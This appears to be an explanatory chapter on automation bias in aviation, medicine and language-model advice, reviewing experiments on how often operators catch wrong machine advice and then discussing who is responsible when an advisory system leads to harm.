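The captain in the invented diversion had nothing on board to check the program's ranking against, but operators often have other information. A pilot who gets a wrong instruction from a machine may have a second instrument that contradicts it, and a doctor can examine the patient again. Engineers who accept a lower level of design assurance because they expect the operator to notice mistakes are counting on the operator to use this information. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested how often people do so, mostly by giving them a machine that is usually right and arranging for it to be wrong.

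### The arithmetic of following advice

Suppose an operator must choose between two actions, one right and one wrong, and a machine recommends one of them. The machine's accuracy, *a*, is the share of cases in which its advice is right. The operator follows right advice at a rate *r* and rejects wrong advice at a rate *w*. The operator succeeds either by following right advice or by rejecting wrong advice, so the accuracy of the two together is:

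joint accuracy = a·r + (1 − a)·w

If the machine is right 95 per cent of the time, and the operator follows 98 per cent of its right advice and rejects 30 per cent of its wrong advice, joint accuracy is 0.931 + 0.015 = 0.946. Suppose the same operator, working alone, is right 90 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 decisions, the errors look like this:

| | Decisions | Errors by the operator alone | Errors with the machine |
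|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's advice is right | 950 | 95 | 19 |
| Machine's advice is wrong | 50 | 5 | 35 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 54 |

The machine nearly halves the total number of errors, but in the 50 cases where its advice is wrong, errors rise from 5 to 35. The table assumes that the operator alone would do equally well on the cases the machine gets right and the cases it gets wrong. If the machine tends to fail on cases that people also find hard, the increase would be smaller.

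With *w* at zero, joint accuracy would still be 0.931, so an organisation that looked only at the average could approve this machine even if its operators never checked anything. A fall in accidents after a new system arrives is therefore poor evidence that operators are catching its mistakes.

The operator's review makes the results slightly worse here. The machine alone would be right 95 per cent of the time, but in 1,000 decisions the operator corrects 15 pieces of wrong advice and rejects 19 pieces of right advice. The review would improve the results only if the operator rejected more than 38 per cent of the wrong advice.

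Counting errors also treats them as equally harmful. If an error in one of the 50 cases did more than about two and a half times as much harm as an error elsewhere, the machine would do more harm than good despite the better average. This is quite possible, since an unusual situation may be both more dangerous and more likely to confuse a machine. Having more than two options adds another difficulty, because a captain who rejects the top-ranked airport can still pick another bad one.

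### Missing a problem and following a false alarm

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an omission error, the operator misses a problem because the machine did not report it. In a commission error, the operator follows wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it. Designers of an alerting system influence which error is more likely when they set the threshold for an alert. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) explains that this threshold sets the balance between missed events and false alerts. A higher threshold leaves more problems for the operator to find unprompted, while a lower one produces more false alerts that the operator must recognize as false.

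Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, measured both kinds of error in an experiment she describes in *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report to NASA. Eighty students did a simplified flying task on a computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced each event and told them what to do. Skitka warned these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right, so they could check everything the aid told them on the same screen.

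Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to report six, and gave a wrong instruction for six.

| What the aid did | Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave right advice | 88 | 83.0 (94%) | 71.9 (82%) |
| Said nothing | 6 | 3.6 (59%) | 5.8 (97%) |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 (35%) | About 6 (100%) |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

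The unaided figure for the wrong instructions is derived from the other averages, and it slightly favors the unaided students because they had no false instruction to resist. Even so, the pattern is close to that of the worked example. The aid improved the average by five events in 100, but accuracy fell sharply whenever the aid was silent or wrong. The students with the aid scored 88.7 and would have scored 88 by always obeying it, so checking it against perfect instruments added less than one correct response.

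The students underestimated the aid's reliability, so overrating it does not explain their errors. They guessed that it was about 82 per cent reliable, both in reporting events and in giving instructions, when the true figure was 94 per cent for each. They followed it more than their own estimate justified. Students who said that the aid had let them off-load responsibility made more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. But they answered after the task, so some may have been describing what they had done rather than why.

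Professional pilots make the same errors. In *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), 25 airline pilots flew simulated flights in a cockpit with electronic displays. They missed roughly half of the failures that the automation did not report. When a message warned of an engine fire that no other instrument confirmed, the pilots shut the engine down. The experimenters had reminded them of five other indicators of a fire, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000).

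A pilot can defend shutting down an engine too readily, since ignoring a real fire is usually worse than losing one engine, but this defence is weaker when a glance at the other indicators would have shown whether the fire was real. Pilots in the experiment also tended to remember signs of the problem that had not been there. An accident investigator who asks a crew whether they checked could therefore get an honest but false answer.

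Air traffic controllers show a similar pattern with a system that predicts conflicts between aircraft. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested experienced controllers in simulated traffic. A reliable aid improved their performance and reduced their mental workload. When the aid missed a particular conflict, however, they were less likely to find it than when they worked without any aid. The controllers who missed it had looked at the radar display less. Because the aid normally found conflicts, they had little reason to do the searching that would have revealed its mistake.

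### A poor route between thunderstorms

People can also accept wrong advice after thinking about it carefully. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to replan four flights around bad weather. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, and all could see current and forecast storms on a map. Ten drew their own routes, and the computer worked out the fuel and time. Another ten could also ask the computer to find a route within limits they set for turbulence and rain. The remaining ten had both functions, and the computer also proposed a route without being asked.

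The third flight went from Cheyenne to San Antonio. The computer proposed an eastern route through a gap between two severe thunderstorms. Summer storms in Texas are unpredictable, and these two could have grown together. An experienced pilot knew to allow for this, but the computer treated the weather forecast as certain.

| Help from the computer | Chose the poor eastern route | Explored more than one general direction |
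|---|---|---|
| Fuel and time only | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Also found routes on request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Also proposed a route unasked | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

With only ten pilots in each group, the difference between one and four could easily be chance. The pilots' reasoning, which they had to speak aloud, is more revealing. Nearly all those who received an unrequested proposal looked at alternatives. Several drew or requested a western route, noticed moderate turbulence in the last third of it, and rejected it for that one fault. They treated the computer's route as the default and accepted it without considering how the storms around it might develop. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

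It is hard to call this carelessness, because a manager reviewing these flights would have found a pilot who compared two routes, checked the weather and gave a reason for the choice.

The first flight showed that drawing a route can change what a pilot notices. The ten pilots without computer proposals had to choose each leg separately, which at one point made them zoom in on a leg close to the forecast storms. Six of them went farther north in case the forecast was wrong. Of the 20 pilots who could have the computer find a route, 18 accepted its suggestion, usually after viewing it on a map of the whole country. Both choices were reasonable on that flight, but a habit of looking only at the whole route would be dangerous on a flight where one leg was the problem.

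Pilots who worked without suggestions made mistakes too. On the second flight, four of the ten who had only fuel and time calculations turned south into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3 per cent more fuel. On the third, one pilot in this group went so far around the storms that he used 24 per cent more fuel than on a better route. Layton and colleagues therefore do not recommend simply removing the computer's suggestions.

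### Showing the problem or showing the answer

Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tail can both cause a stall, but the two stalls need nearly opposite responses from the pilot. Lowering the nose helps after a wing stall but can make a tail stall worse. Pilots also have few ways of telling where the ice is. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports a survey of 386 regional airline pilots in which 93 per cent said they relied mainly on looking for ice, although they cannot see the tail from the cockpit.

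When ice forms on an aircraft, a status display shows the pilot where it is, while a command display recommends a response. Of the four stages of a task, a status display automates the analysis, and a command display also automates the choice. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) reports an experiment with 27 commercial pilots, in which nine used a status display, nine used a command display and nine had neither. Each pilot flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tail and four with no ice. The information on the displays was right 70 per cent of the time.

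Pilots stalled in 30 per cent of cases with no display, 18 per cent with a display that gave right information and 89 per cent with one that gave wrong information. If these rates held for the whole mixture of right and wrong advice, pilots with a display would stall about 39 per cent of the time, more often than pilots without one. The information would have to be right about 83 per cent of the time for the two groups to stall equally often. Wrong information was especially harmful when it came from a command display or when the pilots were unfamiliar with the type of icing.

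A status display probably leads to fewer errors than a command display because the pilot still has to work out a response from the diagnosis, and may notice while doing so that the diagnosis does not fit how the aircraft feels. A pilot who sees only a command can carry it out without considering where the ice is.

Bragg and colleagues suggest a command display when the pilot must respond immediately, and a status display when there is more time or when a wrong action would have very severe consequences. These conditions can conflict. For example, a stall close to the ground is urgent, and a wrong response can be fatal. In such cases, a command display is suitable only if the advice is very reliable, because the pilot has no time to check it. The resolution advisory (RA) is a command display for this kind of emergency.

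Pilots did better when the display also showed how confident the system was in each diagnosis. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave one of two groups of 15 instructor pilots this information, updated continuously. That group stalled less often and was more likely to reverse a mistaken response. Knowing that a system is right 70 per cent of the time does not help a pilot decide whether its current diagnosis is correct, but a fall in its confidence might. However, a system can estimate its confidence only from the information it has, so the diversion program in the invented case could have displayed high confidence in an airport beside a closed cardiac unit.

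### Whether being held accountable helps

If operators miss wrong advice because they are not trying hard enough, holding them accountable for the result should help. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* with students doing a similar computer task. They told some students they would have to explain and justify their performance afterwards, and varied which part of the performance this applied to.

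| Students had to answer for | Fewer automation bias errors? |
|---|---|
| Overall performance | Yes |
| Accuracy of their decisions | Yes |
| Speed of their responses | No |
| Accuracy of their tracking with the joystick | No |

Accountability helped when students had to answer for the decisions that the aid could get wrong. Being accountable for something else gave them no more reason to check the aid, and might have left them less time to do so. The same could happen at work. A traffic manager who has to explain every delay, but never why they accepted a recommendation, has a reason to accept recommendations quickly.

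In the 1998 cockpit experiment with professional pilots, Mosier and colleagues also told some participants that they would be accountable, but it made no significant difference. Pilots who said they already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. That comparison is weaker evidence because the experimenters did not randomly assign pilots to feel accountable, and pilots who are generally more careful may both feel more accountable and check more.

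The most likely reason for the difference is that airline pilots, unlike students in a typical laboratory study, already expect to answer for their decisions, so an experimenter can do little to make them feel more accountable. If this is right, rules that remind professional operators of their responsibility will do little to help them catch wrong advice. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, notes that surprisingly little research has been done on accountability in work with automation, so the conclusion depends heavily on two experiments.

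### Rejecting good advice

Operators can also err by ignoring a machine that is right. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call this disuse, as opposed to misuse, which is relying on automation too much. Disuse is harmful when the machine is accurate. In the worked example, an operator who rejected more than about 7 per cent of the machine's correct advice would do better without the machine.

In *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks like They Think?* (2014), Hilburn, Westin and Borst examined why air traffic controllers turn down good advice. Sixteen controllers first resolved conflicts between aircraft in simulated traffic. Later, they saw the same situations, disguised so they would not recognise them, with a solution that supposedly came from a machine. This was actually either the controller's own earlier solution or a different one from a colleague. Controllers accepted their own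 solutions more often than their colleagues', but still rejected their own about a quarter of the time.

Distrust of machines is one explanation, but people are also inconsistent. A controller who solved the same conflict twice without any machine might choose differently the second time, because turning either aircraft could be safe. For the same reason, rejecting a good solution often does little harm in air traffic control. But the experiment shows that a rejection is weak evidence that the advice was wrong. A log of overrides, like the one members of Congress have requested for SMART, would therefore include both caught mistakes and changes of preference.

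The two kinds of error are hard to reduce together. A warning to distrust the machine may raise *w*, the rate of rejecting wrong advice, but lower *r*, the rate of following right advice. When the machine is right 95 per cent of the time, a fall of one percentage point in *r* reduces accuracy as much as a rise of 19 points in *w* increases it. Operators therefore need help telling right advice from wrong, which general caution does not provide.

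### Doctors with language-model advice

Language models have made the problem more common because they can answer almost any medical question fluently, whether or not the answer is right. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan. Forty-four doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual reference material. The researchers gave one group recommendations without errors and put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for the other group.

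Doctors with error-free advice scored about 85 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, and doctors with partly wrong advice scored about 73 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole loss came from the three cases with wrong advice, it averaged about 28 points per case. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and they did not have to use the recommendations.

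The trial measures how much worse doctors do with wrong advice than with right advice. It had no group working without a language model, so it cannot show whether doctors would have done better alone. Newer models make fewer mistakes than ChatGPT-4o, which improves the average, but this does not in itself make doctors better at catching the remaining mistakes.

Untampered advice from a language model can raise people's average score. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett and colleagues, 2025) tested 70 clinicians on diagnostic cases. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85 per cent, those who gave their own opinion first averaged 82 per cent, and those using conventional resources averaged 75 per cent. The AI alone scored 90 per cent. As in the worked example, people did better with the AI than without it, but no better than the AI alone.

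The small difference between the first two groups is relevant to a theory about the order of work. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) argues that safety engineers who begin with an AI's list of hazards will look for similar hazards and overlook others. He estimates that they spend 60 to 70 per cent of their effort verifying the AI's findings and the rest looking for what it missed. They may also doubt a hazard that the AI did not list, and managers may give them less time because the first draft took only minutes.

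In Siddique's mathematical model, these four effects multiply. If each one left an engineer with 80 per cent of the ability to find hazards, all four together would leave about 41 per cent. He recommends, among other arrangements, that the engineer finish an independent analysis before asking the AI to look for gaps. This is plausible and fits what happened when pilots had to draw their own routes. But the model rests on estimates rather than an experiment, and the effects may overlap instead of multiplying. The trial by Everett and colleagues found no significant advantage in either thinking first or consulting the AI first, but it did not plant wrong advice, so it did not directly test whether thinking first helps people catch it.

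The benefit of AI can also depend on how well it does the task. Siddique cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance reduced performance by 19 percentage points on a task beyond the AI's abilities. Such tasks can be hard to identify because the AI's answer to a task it does badly can look much like its answer to one it does well.

### Time pressure, explanations and training

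Automation bias does not seem to require time pressure, but time pressure may make its consequences worse. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach and colleagues (2025) had 28 pathology experts estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their overall performance, but in 7 per cent of cases an expert abandoned a correct estimate because of wrong advice. This was no more frequent under time pressure, although the experts appeared to rely more heavily on the wrong advice when rushed.

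Handling several tasks at once may hinder people from catching wrong advice more than time pressure does. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) conclude in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier experiments, that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. This applies both to a student using a joystick in an experiment and to a controller covering two positions. Slowing the advice would not help such an operator much unless someone also took over some of the other work.

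Explanations are a popular remedy, and regulators encourage them, but the evidence that they help people reject wrong advice is weak. Jabbour and colleagues tested them in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They showed 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI advice came from a model deliberately biased, for example, to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw an explanation highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model's answer.

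| Help given | Change in diagnostic accuracy from 73% unaided |
|---|---|
| Normal AI | +2.9 points |
| Normal AI with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only about two of the 11 points lost, and that improvement was not statistically significant. When an explanation highlights parts of an X-ray, the clinician still has to work out whether those parts are medically relevant. An explanation that named the patient's age as the main reason for the diagnosis would have been easier to reject. The result is stronger evidence against highlighting than against explanations in general, but it does mean that regulators should ask for evidence that an explanation helps users find errors.

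Training has mixed results. Skitka tested it in a second experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs and each received six wrong instructions.

| What the students learnt beforehand | Average number of wrong instructions followed |
|---|---|
| That they could check the aid's instructions | 3.84 of 6 |
| That they must check them | 3.31 of 6 |
| How people make omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them | 2.59 of 6 |

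Only the lesson about the errors made a significant difference. Even then, students followed more than 40 per cent of the wrong instructions, and no form of training reduced the number of events they missed when the aid failed to report them. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction did not help, probably because the word also appeared when the aid was right. Adding a second person did not help either, although each co-pilot was also doing multiplication problems to simulate other duties. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, and that it affects experts and teams as well as beginners. Skitka's results suggest that training can still reduce one part of the problem, which is how often people follow wrong instructions.

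### From the laboratory to the cockpit

Automated aids in experiments fail far more often than certified systems. The aid in Skitka's first experiment made 12 mistakes in about 67 minutes of work, or one every five or six minutes. An airline pilot may go years without a resolution advisory, let alone a wrong one. Experimenters need frequent failures because they would otherwise wait too long to observe any. But people who see frequent failures have more reason to check, so experimental results may overstate how well operators catch rare failures.

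Other differences work in the opposite direction. A student earning course credit has less to lose than a pilot and has practised for minutes rather than years. A real crew may have colleagues on the ground, and a doctor can ask for another test instead of answering from a written case. The experiments with professionals reduce this concern, but most of them involved a few dozen people at most. They are good evidence that experts accept wrong advice, but they don't reliably indicate how often a particular crew or hospital department will do so. Anyone using a figure for *w* in a safety assessment would need to measure it with the actual system and users.

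The greatest limitation of these experiments for questions of responsibility is that the experimenter always knows the right answer and usually gives participants a way to find it. Skitka's students had perfect gauges, and the pilots in the engine fire experiment had other indicators, so a low *w* there means that people did not use evidence they had. The experiments therefore provide little information about operators without such evidence, like the captain in the invented diversion.

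## Whether having the last word makes a person responsible

It seems fair to hold Skitka's students partly responsible for following wrong instructions they could have checked. Under the pilot-in-command rule, the captain in the hypothetical diversion is also responsible, although he had nothing to check. Whether that is fair depends on what the power to make the final decision shows about a person.

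"Responsible" can mean having a duty or deserving blame. A rule can give someone a duty before anything happens, as the pilot-in-command rule does. If something then goes wrong, that person does not necessarily deserve blame, because they may have done everything the duty reasonably required and still failed.

### The argument for holding the operator responsible

People who defend the usual allocation seldom spell out all their reasons. A fairly complete version would be:

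1. The operator can refuse the advice.
2. The operator can tell when to refuse it.
3. The operator has the time to refuse, and the freedom to do so within the organisation.
4. The operator accepted the role knowing all this.
5. Therefore, the operator is responsible for the outcome.

The label "advisory" supports only the first premise. The others depend on the person's information, workload and employer, which the label does not describe.

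Suppose three captains at different airlines face the emergency in the invented diversion. Each flies to the airport the program ranked first, the one beside the closed cardiac unit, and in each case the passenger dies.

- **Captain Adeyemi** can call a medical advice service on the ground. Her airline's manual warns that the program has no data on hospital departments and tells captains to ask the service. The call would take three minutes and she has 25, but she doesn't make it because the program has always been right before.
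- **Captain Brandt** has no such service, and his radio link to the airline has failed. His manual explains that the program considers the distance to a hospital, but does not mention departments.
- **Captain Costa** works for an airline that requires captains to use the top-ranked airport unless this would endanger the aircraft. A flight attendant who used to be a nurse in the city tells her that the cardiac unit closes at weekends. Costa asks the airline for permission to go to the other airport. A manager refuses, and reminds her that the airline demoted a colleague for ignoring a ranking.

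| Premise | Adeyemi | Brandt | Costa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can refuse | Yes | Yes | Yes in law, but not under company rules |
| Can tell when to refuse | Yes, by calling | No | Yes, if the flight attendant is right |
| Has time and freedom | Yes | Yes, but no reason to use them | Time, but little freedom |
| Accepted the role knowing this | Yes | No, because nobody told him about the gap | Only if she knew about the company rule |

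The second premise has to mean that the operator could have found out with reasonable effort. Otherwise Adeyemi could excuse herself by saying she didn't know about the unit, when she didn't know because she hadn't asked. On this reading, the argument holds in her case. She deserves blame for not calling, and for the death too if the other hospital would probably have saved the passenger.

The argument fails for Brandt. Reasonable checking requires some sign of where to look, and he had none. Being more suspicious would not have told him what to check. The hospital could have lost power, or the road to it could have flooded. If a captain tried to check everything that a program might not account for, the patient would die before the aircraft landed.

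Costa is the hardest case. American law gives her final authority whatever her employer's manual requires, and a passenger's life matters more than her career. She deserves some blame for complying if she was confident that the unit had closed, but much less if she had only a stranger's vague memory of the opening hours. The manager deserves at least as much blame as she does, because he had the same information, was not flying an aircraft, and could have removed the obstacle with one sentence.

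Pilots must also obey resolution advisories, but the equipment that issues them has better information than the pilot. Costa's airline, by contrast, prevented the person with better information from using it.

The fourth premise adds less than it seems to. By taking the job, all three captains accepted a duty to look after their passengers, and with it a duty to learn about their tools. But taking the job did not give Brandt knowledge of hospital departments.

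### The responsibility-authority double bind

Costa's predicament is an old one in research on computer advice. Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, analysed an imaginary expert computer that asks a user for data and produces a solution. Its designers concentrated on making it usually right and left the user to feed it data and filter out its bad solutions. The user is responsible for the outcome and has the authority to override the computer "in principle".

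Woods doubted that users would have authority over the decision in practice, because they can only accept or reject a finished answer. He warned of a "responsibility/authority double-bind", in which some users reject everything and look for evidence that the machine is unreliable. Others stop deciding, because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them. He contrasted this with consulting a human specialist, who usually takes over both authority and responsibility for the problem.

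An organisation makes the bind worse if it punishes both kinds of mistake. If the passenger dies, it can blame Costa for ignoring the program or, if she followed it, for a decision over which she had final authority. The prospect of blame then doesn't help her choose between the airports.

Woods also suggested describing the user's filtering with two quantities from signal detection theory. Sensitivity is the ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the response criterion is how much evidence the user needs before accepting or rejecting one. Adeyemi could have raised her sensitivity by making the call, and she might have made it if she had expected to justify her choice. Brandt's sensitivity to this gap was zero, so more fear of blame could only have changed his criterion and made him reject good and bad rankings alike.

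The best reply is that taking advice does not normally put anyone in a bind. A judge hears expert witnesses and remains responsible for the judgment, and nobody thinks this is a bind. Woods himself recommended treating a machine's output as evidence or testimony that helps a person decide, rather than as a solution to accept or reject. A captain who treats the ranking this way can ask for more evidence and pick any airport on the map.

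This is a good answer for Adeyemi, who had the means to get more evidence, but a weak one for an operator who has seconds to act, and it does not help Brandt. It also assumes that operators keep the expertise to weigh the evidence. Woods worried that people who stop solving problems themselves would lose the skill to recognise a bad solution.

### Moral crumple zones

After an accident, the operator is often the most visible person involved. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

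One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps that the automatic system had started, and more than a third of the reactor core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. The presidential commission found systemic problems too, but wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

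Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to stopping there, because other people had designed the control room and had tolerated a recurring blockage in the pipes for weeks. She observes that when officials speak of "human error", they usually mean the operator's error and not the designer's.

Her other main case concerns what counts as a malfunction. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, the pilots stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people aboard died. For part of the descent, the aircraft's angle was so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning started again.

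Elish argues that, under the certification standards, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. No certificate covered how the autopilot and the crew interacted, so the pilots were the only remaining part of the system that could have failed. The same reasoning could be applied to Brandt. His program worked exactly as its developers had specified, so an investigator who looks only for malfunctions will attribute the failure to the captain.

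Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians had no sign that anything was wrong except patients' complaints of pain. The accidents also became public slowly, after inquiries had already found a software error and assigned fault to the manufacturer. An inquiry into Brandt's flight would have no such error to find.

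Later writers have applied the idea in other fields. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a nurse who is blamed for missing a medical chatbot's dangerous recommendation. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), on military teams of humans and AI, distinguishes operators who do not understand the situation from those who do but feel like cogs in a machine. Brandt belongs to the first group and Costa to the second. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) suggests asking whether a role demands too much of the operator or contains conflicting duties, which is a more useful test than asking who was closest to the accident.

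The strongest reply is that an operator can be at fault even when many others are too. *What's my role?* (2024) analyses the 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber test car with a safety driver behind the wheel killed a pedestrian. It treats the driver as blameworthy for monitoring poorly and intervening late. It also finds that Uber's self-driving unit had underestimated how far drivers would come to trust the automation, had not monitored the driver's attention, and had discouraged staff from raising safety concerns. Blaming Uber does not require blaming the driver less. Similarly, if Adeyemi's airline knew that its captains rarely called the medical service, the airline was also at fault, but she could still have radioed the service.

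Elish chose a few famous accidents and looked mainly at American press coverage, so her evidence shows that moral crumple zones occur but not how often. She thinks it reasonable to hold humans accountable, since machines cannot answer to society. Her argument supports looking beyond the operator before assigning blame, but it does not excuse every operator who could blame an automated system.

### Responsibility that exceeds ability

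Flemisch and colleagues (2012) require more generally that ability, authority, control and responsibility be consistent with one another. Adeyemi's position roughly meets this requirement. Brandt has more responsibility than ability, and Costa has more responsibility than practical authority. Their airlines would need different remedies, because better information would help Brandt but be useless to Costa without permission to act on it.

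A pilot who delegates authority to automation but keeps the responsibility also has the work of monitoring it. In the talk reported by Aerospace America, Pritchett cited a 1951 National Research Council report on how badly people do such monitoring. She added that most automation cannot detect when it has reached its limits and alert the person, who therefore has to keep watching for a rare failure.

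An advisory system adds the work of checking its advice. A captain who verified every fact behind a ranking would save little time by using the program. An airline therefore can't justify the purchase by the time saved and also rely on the captain's thorough checking for safety, because that checking would take up most of the time saved.

A defender can reply that people in command have always answered for things they could not see. A ship's captain, for example, answers for the accident when an officer runs the ship aground while the captain is asleep. If knowing less made people less responsible, operators would have a reason to avoid learning about their equipment, and organisations would have less reason to teach them.

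This is a serious problem for anyone who wants responsibility to match ability exactly. But the ship's captain can train the officers, leave standing orders and ask to be woken, and can deserve blame for not doing so. Brandt had no such influence over the program. The fair way to discourage deliberate ignorance is to blame people for passing up chances to learn, which does not require blaming those who never had any.

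### The case for a single final authority

Even if Brandt deserves no blame, there are good reasons to give him the final decision. In an emergency, the program, the controller and the airline may give conflicting instructions, and somebody has to choose. At Überlingen, it wasn't even clear which of the Tupolev's pilots was in command. If everyone knows in advance who decides, nobody loses time waiting for someone else to act.

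The person on the spot may also have information that the system lacks. According to Pritchett, technical malfunctions occur on about 20 per cent of normal airline flights, and pilots usually deal with them without fuss. Accident statistics leave out these successes, which makes pilots look less useful than they are. Costa's flight attendant also had relevant knowledge, but the airline's rule made it worthless. A rule that gave the program the last word would have done the same.

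These are strong arguments for giving the captain authority and a duty to use it carefully. They support blame only when the captain had a reasonable chance to use that authority well. An airline can tell Brandt that the decision is his and still accept, after the flight, that he made the best decision available to him.

Defenders also point out that other professionals accept such duties. An engineer who signs a bridge design is responsible for calculations that colleagues did, and few people call this unfair. But the engineer can demand to see the calculations and refuse to sign until they arrive. The comparison therefore supports giving captains more information about the program and protecting them when they refuse its advice, rather than only holding them responsible for the decision.

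Making the captain answer for every outcome is a simple rule, which makes it easier to apply. It is reasonable if "answer for" means explaining what happened, since the captain's account will help to prevent the next accident, but much less reasonable if it means being punished. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, note that some forms of civil liability require only a causal connection, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

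### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's paper comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where critics feared that nobody would be responsible for a machine's killings. Many governments and scholars agreed that humans should keep "meaningful" control, but had no detailed account of what that meant. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* explains that the word "meaningful" is there because involving a person does not by itself make that person effective. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for meaningful control, tracking and tracing, and intend them for civilian systems as well.

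Under the tracking condition, a system, including its people and procedures as well as the machine, must respond to the relevant facts and to the human reasons that matter in the situation. The idea comes partly from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that people know something only if they would not believe it if it were false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure of tracking with software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have called a husky in snow a wolf.

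The diversion program has a similar weakness. It uses distance to a hospital as a proxy for the chance of treatment, which works as long as the hospital can treat the patient. Its ranking would be the same even if the hospital's cardiac unit were closed.

On Adeyemi's flight, the wider system could have tracked the relevant fact, because the medical service would have supplied it, but she left the service out. On Brandt's flight, nothing could have brought the fact to the cockpit. On Costa's flight, she received the fact and it would have changed her decision, but the company rule kept it from changing the destination.

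Costa's flight did, however, respond to the airline's reasons for wanting uniform decisions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control while serving bad goals, and that people may disagree about whose reasons are relevant. Most people would put the patient's survival above the airline's wish for uniformity, but that moral judgement is not part of the condition.

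The tracing condition requires at least one human, among those who design or use the system, who meets two requirements:

- The person understands what the system can do and what effects it may have, or is in a position to understand this.
- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects.

A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of the crash, but is responsible because of the earlier choice to drink. Philosophers call this "tracing". Van den Hoven applied similar reasoning to pilots and collision avoidance systems. Pilots should check before a flight that their equipment will let them do what they ought to do, or have someone check it for them. A pilot who neglects this and later has no way to avoid a collision can be responsible because of that neglect.

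If Brandt had skipped a course that explained the gaps in the database, he would be in that position. But pilots cannot inspect everything. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that pilots must rely on engineers, mechanics and inspectors, and that responsibility may trace back to those people when a pilot is not at fault. They add that designers must make it reasonably easy for users to find out what a system can do.

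Adeyemi, Costa and Costa's manager each meet both parts of the tracing condition. For Brandt's flight, whether anyone meets it depends on the program's developers. Suppose they know that the database has no departments but assume that captains will make their own enquiries, while Brandt knows that he answers for the flight but thinks the program has checked the hospital. Nobody then has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility that the condition requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers and military commanders. Calling a system advisory can help to create this gap, because the label encourages developers to think of checking as somebody else's job.

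The two conditions are more useful for detecting such a gap than for dividing blame. Tracing requires only one suitable person, so it does not settle how to divide blame between Costa and the manager. It is also unclear how easily someone must be able to learn about a system to count as "in a position to understand" it.

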